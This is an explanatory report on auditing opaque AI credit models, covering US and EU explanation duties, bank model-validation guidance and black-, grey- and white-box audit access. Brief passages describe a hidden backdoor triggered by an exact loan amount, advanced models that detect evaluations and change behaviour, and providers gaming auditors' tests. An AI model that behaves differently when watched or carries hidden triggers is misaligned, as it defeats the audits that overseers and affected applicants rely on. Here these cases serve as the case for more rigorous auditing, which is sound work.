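# Auditing opaque AI models in companies: why they resist accountability, which audit methods exist and where they fail

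## What makes a model opaque and what an audit must establish

An opaque model, or black box, is a computer model whose workings people cannot follow from input to output because the model is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or they can access it only through a vendor's interface. Companies use such models to score loan applications, sort job candidates, price insurance and flag suspected fraud. In an audit, someone independent of the people who built a system systematically checks claims about it against a stated standard. Opacity makes an audit harder, but the audit is still necessary because a customer, court or regulator can ask why the system made a decision, whether it does anything it should not, and who is responsible for any harm.

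A lender might pay to use a credit model that an outside company builds and supplies. That company is the provider, and the lender, which uses the model to make decisions, is the deployer. When someone applies for a loan, the lender's software sends the provider thirty features (the model's input variables), including income, existing debt, missed payments and years of credit history. The provider's server returns a score between 0 and 1,000, and the lender approves applications that score 600 or more. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 571, and the applicant asks why. The lender's staff can see the thirty values they sent and the score they received, but not how the model calculated it.

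### Written rules and learned models

A lender could instead work from written rules, such as "refuse if monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income". Someone chose that rule and can defend it. A reviewer can read it, and the reason for a refusal is the rule the applicant failed.

A learned model gets its rules from data rather than from a programmer. To build a model that predicts loan repayment, for example, developers collect records of past loans, each listing the borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid. They then choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program compares the formula's predictions with what happened, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished model is the formula with its final weights. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note in *Algorithmic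 Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that this fitting often produces complicated and unintuitive relationships between inputs and outputs.

A toy network with two features shows why reading the weights does not reveal the reasons. Let I stand for income and D for debt, in some convenient unit. The network first computes two intermediate quantities:

h₁ = max(0, I − D)
h₂ = max(0, I + D − 3)

The score is h₁ − 2h₂. Income has a weight of +1 in both lines, but whether more income helps depends on the other weights and on the rest of the application. For an applicant with I = 1 and D = 0, raising income to 1.5 raises the score from 1 to 1.5. For an applicant with I = 2 and D = 1.5, raising income from 2 to 2.5 lowers the score from −0.5 to −1.

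A person can trace two intermediate quantities by hand. A network with thirty features and two layers of 64 intermediate quantities each has 6,209 parameters, and it is still tiny by current standards. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Each parameter can be read, but a person cannot hold their joint effect in mind.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a distinction by the philosopher Anders Søgaard between not knowing why a model gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training produced its parameters from the training data. The applicant's question is about an output. An auditor who suspects that old, biased lending decisions shaped the model is asking about training, and even the builders may be unable to answer. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers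 with full access to the learning process may not understand how their network learns.

### Complexity, secrecy and distance

The toy network illustrates opacity from complexity, which affects everyone, including the provider's engineers. Opacity from secrecy affects only outsiders. Opacity from distance affects a company that depends on a model someone else controls, and it can persist even when the provider is willing to talk. Each kind needs a different remedy, and a credit model bought from a provider may well have all three.

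*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what produced a specific output. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports a similar view from meetings with regulated firms, where several participants called the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs untenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring.

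Cofone and Strandburg think companies overstate this. They argue that a company chooses how complex a model to use and can disclose useful information about even the most inscrutable one, such as its objective and training data. The disagreement is smaller when the question is specific. A description of the training data could show that the credit model was trained on loans from a period when lenders avoided certain districts, which matters to an auditor, but it would not show why this applicant scored 571.

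Secrecy is the source of opacity that disclosure can remove. The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) classes it as a simple statistical model that is opaque because it is protected as a trade secret, so a reviewer with statistical training could assess how it works if the owner gave access.

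Owners usually give two reasons for refusing. One is that people would game the system, meaning that they would make themselves look more eligible than they are. Cofone and Strandburg answer that a disclosure seriously raises this risk only under four conditions:

- the model relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker really wants to measure;
- the disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change;
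- changing them costs less than it gains;
- the change improves the score without improving true eligibility.

An applicant who learns that debt matters and pays some off fails the last condition, and the lender has gained a better borrower.

The other reason is trade secrecy, where the lender's case is harder to judge. Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of secrecy claims for systems that governments build or commission, because the public has already paid for the development. They accept that a commercial developer may be justified in worrying that competitors will copy its work, but they still favour limited or staged disclosure over none. Disclosure to an auditor also exposes less than publication does.

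Companies that buy their AI often have little direct view of how it works. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British finance, surveyed 196 firms for an October 2026 report. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), outside suppliers accounted for 39% of the AI systems reported and 53% of those with high materiality. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. In the previous survey, in 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it, which Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* linked to the growing use of third-party systems.

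A one-off disclosure from the vendor only partly makes up for the lender's distance from the model. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum chaired by Bank of England and FCA officials, record that firms have a limited view of how vendors design models, when performance changes and when updates arrive, and that updates often come at short notice. A document that describes the credit model accurately in March may be wrong by June. The lender therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep providing information and to give notice of each new version.

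The lender also cannot easily judge the product by its results. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision systems to what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot assess even after using them. In lending, for example, a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender never learns which refusals were mistakes.

### Audit, explanation, transparency and accountability

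*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, explainability and auditability, which people often treat as if one implied the others. It uses transparency to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and use, while explainability concerns making those processes understandable to humans. An audit tests the system against a standard, and an auditor can do that whether or not the system is transparent or explainable.

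In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found that financial authorities have no agreed definition of "explanation". American agencies focus on how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's principles focus on whether the people affected can understand how it reached the outcome. An explanation could therefore satisfy the American agencies even if the people affected can't understand it.

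*LAAF* (2026), a paper on applications of language models, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same test to AI and finds that too often people cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. In the lending case, the lender and the provider are the actors who can answer, and the forum might be a court or a regulator.

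Each of the four can exist without the others. If the provider published every weight and every line of training code, the model would be transparent, but the applicant would still have no explanation. A lender that wrote to the applicant only that "existing debt was too high" would be giving an explanation without transparency, and the applicant could not tell whether it was true.

The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS while the tool's method remained a trade secret. It compared the risk ratings with what defendants went on to do, and reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Accountability was only partial. According to Rost, several jurisdictions restricted or withdrew such tools after criticism, but neither the developer nor the courts using COMPAS have to justify its errors in a structured forum. Diakopoulos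 (2026) makes the general point in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information which others must then understand and use.

Accountability is also possible without an explanation of the model, but the regulator needs information about the lender's conduct. It can ask the lender why it bought this product, how it tested it and who approved the cutoff of 600, and can penalise poor answers, even though nobody can explain how the network arrived at a score of 571.

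### The three jobs of the audit

The audit's most familiar job is to explain a decision. When a lender refuses an applicant under a written rule, the reason it gives is the one that produced the refusal. When the model is opaque, the lender has to use a separate method to compute an explanation afterwards. This post-hoc explanation may sound sensible while misdescribing what the model did, so the applicant loses a reason that anyone can check against the computation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading explanations among the known limits of such methods. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that an explanation should contain enough information for people to verify it and to object, a standard that many post-hoc explanations would fail.

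The auditor must also look for malicious or hidden behaviour, which can't be found by reading an opaque model. Suppose someone at the provider wants every application for exactly 7,413 pounds to pass. In ordinary code, this requires a line that mentions 7,413, and a careful reviewer will probably notice it. In a learned model, the same behaviour can be spread across small adjustments to thousands of weights. It is called a backdoor because it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testing is a weak substitute for reading, because thirty features with ten possible values each allow 10³⁰ different applications, and a million test cases cover only one in 10²⁴ of them.

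A model's behaviour can also stay hidden without anyone concealing it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a warning from insurance supervisors that unlawful patterns can go undetected in models that nobody can explain. Some recent models among the most advanced systems also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Rost argues that access to weights and training logs does not solve this. He also hypothesises, from six cases that he rated alone, that opacity changes in kind as systems exceed their overseers' abilities. A credit model that only returns a score is far from such systems on his range.

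Finally, an audit must assign responsibility. When a lender buys a model, a refusal can depend on the people who supplied the data, those who trained the model, the provider that sells it, the lender that set the cutoff and the clerk who typed in the application. If the refusal was wrong, any of them could be at fault, and the model's opacity prevents anyone from tracing the error to its source. The lender can blame the model, and the provider can blame the lender's data. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers may benefit from this confusion, and that nobody should take their claims about opacity at face value.

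Rules can assign some of the responsibility by role. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that, according to the FCA, firms using AI remain responsible for outcomes to consumers, so the applicant knows whom to address. To show that the provider was at fault, the lender would need an audit trail, which is a record of inputs, model versions, outputs, actions and approvals that lets someone reconstruct the decision. The FCA found gaps in this kind of documentation at some firms.

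### What the applicant, the auditor and the regulator want to know

The applicant wants to know whether the lender had the facts right, what counted most against the application, and what would have to change for it to be approved. If the reply seems wrong, the applicant also needs someone with the power to reverse the decision.

The lender's internal auditor starts by checking whether the model predicts repayment among this lender's customers as well as the provider claims in its sales documents. The auditor also checks which version produced the score of 571 and whether the same thirty values would produce it again today. This auditor had no part in building the model but works for a company that would prefer a favorable result. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. If the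 team that runs the lending product did the checking, Diakopoulos would call it an evaluation, not an audit.

The regulator is interested in the applicant mostly as one case among many. It wants to know whether the lender's refusals unlawfully discriminate against some groups, whether its managers understand and control the model they bought, and which of them is responsible for it. The regulator's staff need more technical detail than a customer does, as insurance supervisors also recognise in their guidance. A letter with two plain reasons may be enough for the applicant, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from it about the other people the lender refused that year.

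## What companies must be able to explain, and to whom

Different laws govern what a lender must tell a refused applicant and what it must show a regulator. The applicant can demand the reasons for one decision, while the regulator can ask for documents, test results and records covering the model's whole life. Both sets of duties vary by country, so a lender that does business in the United States and the European Union must give an applicant who scores 571 a different answer in each place.

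### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules for applying it in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The lender can't just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards, even if all its staff know for certain is that the applicant scored 571 and needed 600.

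The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. No set number of reasons is required, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Trade secrets cause little trouble here because the lender has to name factors, but not their weights or the formula. The rules contain no exception for a lender whose vendor refuses to name the factors.

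If a person takes part in the decision, the reasons have to come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose the lender treated scores between 560 and 599 as a gray band and sent those applications to a loan officer, who then refused this applicant. The letter would need reasons from both the score and the officer's judgement, because both contributed to the refusal.

Regulation B does not prescribe one method for picking the principal reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable ones, which are easiest to follow on a traditional scorecard, where each feature earns points and the total is the score. The lender compares the applicant's points on each feature with an average and reports the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or from all applicants. With invented figures for four of the thirty features, the comparison might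 look like this:

| Feature | This applicant's points | Average for applicants at or just above 600 | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 38 | 60 | 66 |
| Missed payments | 64 | 70 | 95 |
| Income | 88 | 90 | 104 |
| Years of credit history | 51 | 55 | 65 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, the applicant falls short by 22 points on existing debt and 6 on missed payments. Compared with all applicants, the shortfall is 28 points on existing debt and 31 on missed payments. Two honest lenders with the same scorecard could therefore list different reasons first in the letter, and both would comply.

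A learned model does not assign points to each feature. As the toy network showed, the effect of income can depend on debt, so the lender has no list of points to compare. It has to compute each feature's contribution to the score with a post-hoc method and then show that the result is accurate.

### What remains after the CFPB withdrew its circulars

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying that they did not understand their own methods. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders would have to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

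A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), addresses the use of checklists. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for adverse action, and a lender with an unusual model may be tempted to tick the closest one. For example, if the model marked an applicant down for changing employers often and the lender ticked "length of employment", the applicant might stay in one job for years and still get a poor score.

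Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In the notice withdrawing them, which covered 67 documents, the agency cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute any of the documents' conclusions (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The agency also said that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" and that it would not enforce or rely on the documents, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

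The underlying duty still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The rule against simply ticking the closest listed reason also still applies, since the 2022 circular took it from a comment in Regulation B's appendix. But the agency's plain statement that opacity is no excuse no longer stands. A lender now has more room to argue that an approximate explanation is accurate enough, although nothing in the regulation's wording supports that argument.

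The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the amendments removed disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The law firm considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the statute. The notice rules were not among the main changes, and the comments on selecting reasons remain in effect.

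The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies if the lender relied on information from outside its own files and the application. The lender must then disclose that it did so, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors behind that score (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). These factors do not replace the ECOA reasons, because they explain the score, not the refusal. The distinction matters more as lenders use new kinds of data. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that a refused borrower's rights over a rental history depend on how the lender obtained it.

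### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions and gives people a right to ask about them, but it doesn't require lenders to send a list of reasons after every refusal. Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

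It was long unclear which company owed these duties when one calculated a score and another used it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

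The Court rejected this last argument. According to the National Law Review, it held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the Article 22 duties fall on the agency as well as the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

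The bought-in credit model fits this pattern closely, since the lender refuses every application that scores under 600. However, the GDPR places these duties on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. The provider could argue that, unlike SCHUFA, it is only a processor because it runs software on the lender's instructions. If that argument succeeds, the duties stay with the lender, which must then get the necessary information from the provider by contract.

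On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian customer could not get a mobile phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, and another court asked the CJEU what the company had to provide. The CJEU answered that it had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how.

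The Court ruled out an algorithm or a complex formula as an explanation, because most people could not understand it. It suggested that telling the customer how much a change in her data would have altered the result might be clear enough. The explanation must also be concise and easy to access, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. This standard is stricter for lenders than Regulation B. "Existing debt" would be an acceptable reason in an American notice, but a European customer could object that it doesn't show how the company used the figure.

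Secrecy comes up more often under this standard. Under the procedure the Court prescribed, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (closed-door) procedure. Austrian law had generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion. The provider of the credit model can therefore withhold its weights from the applicant, but calling them secret does not exempt it from this review.

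### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 covers decisions made *solely* by automated means, so a lender could ask a loan officer to consider each score before refusing, and then argue that a person made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling may defeat that argument if the officer nearly always follows the score, but if the officer really weighs other evidence, it is doubtful whether the GDPR right applies.

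Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills much of this gap. It entitles an affected person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human takes part in making it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness.

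The lender, not the provider, owes this explanation. Article 13 requires the provider to give the lender instructions for use, including, where applicable, information about features of the system that help explain its output. Article 86 has no trade-secret clause, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law. A court would probably weigh a secrecy claim much as the CJEU did in the Austrian case. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to this explanation, so Article 15 of the GDPR may come first for a fully automated refusal.

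It is not entirely clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028.

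Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, which has been postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because Annex III names the systems. A cautious lender would prepare its explanations now, especially since the GDPR already requires similar ones for automated refusals.

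### Can current explanation methods satisfy Article 86?

On a strict reading, companies that rely on post-hoc explanations often can't meet this requirement. An explanation of the main elements of a decision has to identify what drove it, so a lender that refuses everyone with a score under 600 has to explain what drove the score. Post-hoc methods only estimate this. Their estimates can be inaccurate or unstable, and the methods also have mathematical limits. A fluent explanation that might be wrong is hardly "meaningful" to someone deciding whether to contest a refusal. On this view, a lender that cannot verify its explanations should not use the model for these decisions, which is close to the position the CFPB took in its withdrawn circular.

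Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. On the lenient reading, this does not include reconstructing the model's internal calculations. A lender can state accurately which data it sent, what score came back, where the cutoff lay and whether a person reviewed the case. It can also state what change would have produced an approval, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it again. Legislators are unlikely to have intended a duty to explain the internal calculations, because deployers rarely have the model's weights and often could not fulfil it.

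The two sides disagree mostly about whether the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the score. If a loan officer treats the score as one item among several, the lenient reading is plausible. In the running example, however, the score alone decides the outcome, so a letter describing only the procedure would omit what the applicant asked about. The Austrian ruling concerns a different law, but it is the best available guide, and it partly supports both sides. The Court was willing to accept a simple statement of what would have changed the result, but it required the explanation to give the principles *actually* applied, so one that merely sounds right is not enough. Current methods can produce an explanation in the required form, but the lender still has to test whether it is true.

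### Two letters to the refused applicant

The lender could write:

> Your application did not reach the score required by our credit scoring system.

This explanation is accurate but meets none of the legal requirements. Regulation B specifically names it as an insufficient reason. The GDPR requires the lender to tell the applicant which personal data it used and how, and without that information the applicant could not check whether the lender had the right facts. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the main elements of the decision, which this explanation also leaves out.

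A better letter would be:

> We refused your application mainly because of your existing debt of 18,400 euros. A credit model supplied by another company used this figure and the 29 other items on the attached list to calculate a score of 571. Our system automatically refuses applications that score below 600. If your debt had been 14,900 euros and everything else the same, your score would have been 602. You can correct any item, and you can ask a member of our staff to review the decision.

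This explanation reveals no weights or formulas. Its first sentence would satisfy Regulation B if debt really was the only principal reason. The rest goes further than American law requires. It gives a European applicant the data, the procedure and a change that would have altered the result, and offers the human review that Article 22 guarantees.

To write the letter's fourth sentence, the lender has to send the application to the provider's server again with the lower debt and get 602 from the same version of the model. Even that does not prove the first sentence, because clearing one missed payment might have raised the score just as much. In that case, missed payments may also be a principal reason, and Regulation B would not allow the lender to leave them out. If the provider has updated the model since the refusal, the lender can learn little about the first run from the second.

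### Documents and logs under the AI Act

A supervisor will want evidence that a letter like this can be trusted and that the lender could write one for any refused applicant. The AI Act's high-risk duties, now due in December 2027 for credit scoring, largely require companies to create that evidence in advance.

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must prepare technical documentation under Article 11 of the EU AI Act. It covers the system's purpose and versions, its main design choices, the origin and characteristics of the training data, the tests and their results, and the arrangements for human oversight. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Applicants assessed by the system have no right to see it, so the provider has fewer reasons for secrecy.

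Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail for people to identify risks and monitor its operation. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and a bank keeps them with the records that financial law already requires.

The Act leaves the contents of a credit model's log fairly open. A log that recorded only the time of each request and the score returned would be little use in a dispute. To reconstruct this refusal, the lender would also need the thirty values and the model version, and it might have to ask the provider for the version. Six months is also short, because an applicant who complained after eight could find that the lender had lawfully deleted the logs, unless other rules required it to keep them.

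### Model validation in American banks

American bank supervisors rely less on binding rules. From 2011 their main guidance on models was a letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

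SR 26-2 describes validation, the check on whether a model performs as expected, as three kinds of work:

- Reviewers assess the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, they may use interpretability measures or compare it with other models.
- Outcomes analysis sets the model's outputs against what later happened.
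- Ongoing monitoring looks for deterioration as products, customers or market conditions change.

Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank cannot wait, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

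Outcomes analysis can't reveal the credit model's mistaken refusals, because refused applicants never get a loan to repay. The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a mistaken refusal that costs the bank almost nothing may barely count as model risk, even if it matters a great deal to the applicant.

The agencies recognise that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology of a model it buys, but they hold the model to the same standard. The bank should understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and should keep checking that it is accurate and fit for its purpose. If the vendor customised the model, the bank should document and justify the adjustments. The guidance does not explain how a bank can understand a design that its vendor will not disclose. In practice, this depends on the contract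 and on what the bank can learn by testing.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to the credit model. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They said a bank's general risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a contributed article in American Banker, objects that this leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI.

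In April the OCC said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request would gather comments without imposing rules. The agencies were still planning it in June, when CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described it, and had apparently not issued it by November. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

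CNA's sources said in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. By October, examiners had moved on to asking whether banks can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI systems. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements, but examiners may consider whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. They may also consider who is responsible under a vendor contract when a model's error harms a customer.

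If the lender uses a language model to draft its refusal letters, SR 26-2 covers the model that produced the score of 571 but not the one that wrote the explanation. ECOA doesn't distinguish between the two, and the lender must be able to justify every reason in the letter.

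## Choosing the access an audit needs

Whether the lender can justify its reasons depends on how much of the model it or its auditor can examine. The provider might only let them submit test applications and read the scores, or it might also let them inspect the weights and training records and question its engineers. An auditor can answer different questions with each kind of access, so it should write down its questions before negotiating.

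### Four levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. They added outside-the-box access to cover information about how a company developed and uses a system.

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to check whether the applicant would have passed with a debt of 14,900 euros, because the auditor can submit that figure and see the score. But the auditor would miss a backdoor triggered by one exact loan amount unless they happened to try that amount.

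Grey-box access adds limited internal information, most often the probabilities behind an output. Suppose the credit model estimates a probability of default, rounds it to a score, and uses the applicant's district as one of its thirty features. Two applications that differ only in district might both score 571, with estimates of 14.31% and 14.34%. The auditor can see from the estimates, but not from the scores, that district affects the model's estimate. The auditor still cannot tell from the probabilities whether the model learned this from real differences in repayment or from old lending habits.

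A lender that wants "grey-box" access should list the items it wants in the contract instead of relying on the term. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for the logs, prompts and settings that a deployer holds when it doesn't have the weights.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train the model further. The auditor can then determine whether the model ignores the district altogether. If every first-layer weight on that feature is zero, the district makes no difference to any application, which test queries could never establish. Other features might still act as a proxy for it. An auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the provider's engineers knew about a fault.

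Outside-the-box access lets the auditor examine training data, documents and code, and question staff. The auditor can then determine whether the provider trained the model on loans from a period of biased lending, but not how the finished model treats a particular applicant. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the same data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the rest of the training process.

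Auditors can still catch a bad decision early by reading development records. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula might have made the company justify it sooner.

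### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors only send inputs to a system and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so their results depend on how well they guess which ones matter. A provider that knows the tests can correct the model's answers on those cases and leave the underlying fault in place. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, they may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the language model or from a filter in front of it.

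An auditor who has the weights can search more systematically, because the weights let them compute the gradient directly. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how much the output would change for a small change in each input. With only the outputs, an auditor of the credit model would need about thirty extra queries to estimate the gradient for a single application, and would have to repeat them at every step of the search. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, language models from 2023, began as white-box attacks on openly available models. An auditor with the weights can also train the model further, which can bring back harmful abilities that its developer had taught it to suppress.

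Most of this evidence comes from language and image models, whose inputs vary far more than loan applications do. Thirty extra queries take little time, so the gain in speed matters less for the credit model. The paper also surveys other work rather than comparing audits of the same system, although other researchers have since given audit teams different access to one model. Its point that testing cannot prove a flaw is absent still applies to lending. With 10³⁰ possible applications, clean test results cannot rule out a backdoor in the credit model.

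Cen and Alur argue that every audit needs at least black-box access. Documents and data describe how a company made a model, but only the finished model provides evidence that an auditor can attribute to the system in use. Queries reveal few trade secrets and let the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. The auditor can reuse the same test on the next version or a competitor's product. Models are also easier to test than a company's staff, because an auditor can query a model thousands of times at little cost, and staff can behave better than usual when they know they are being tested.

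A provider could send the auditor's queries to a different model from the one its customers use, so Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. They do list manipulation among the problems that need more work, and cryptographic checks can address part of it.

To decide when an auditor needs more than queries, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical test. They write g(f) for the amount by which a model f exceeds a limit, so the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If a rule allowed two groups' approval rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points, the formula would be:

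g(f) = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − 0.05

The auditor starts from a presumption and tests whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Suppose the model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, a gap of 10 points, which is 5 more than the rule allows. With records of 50 applicants from each group, the measured gap has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 10 points, so the auditor usually can't reject a presumption of compliance. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and the violation is clear.

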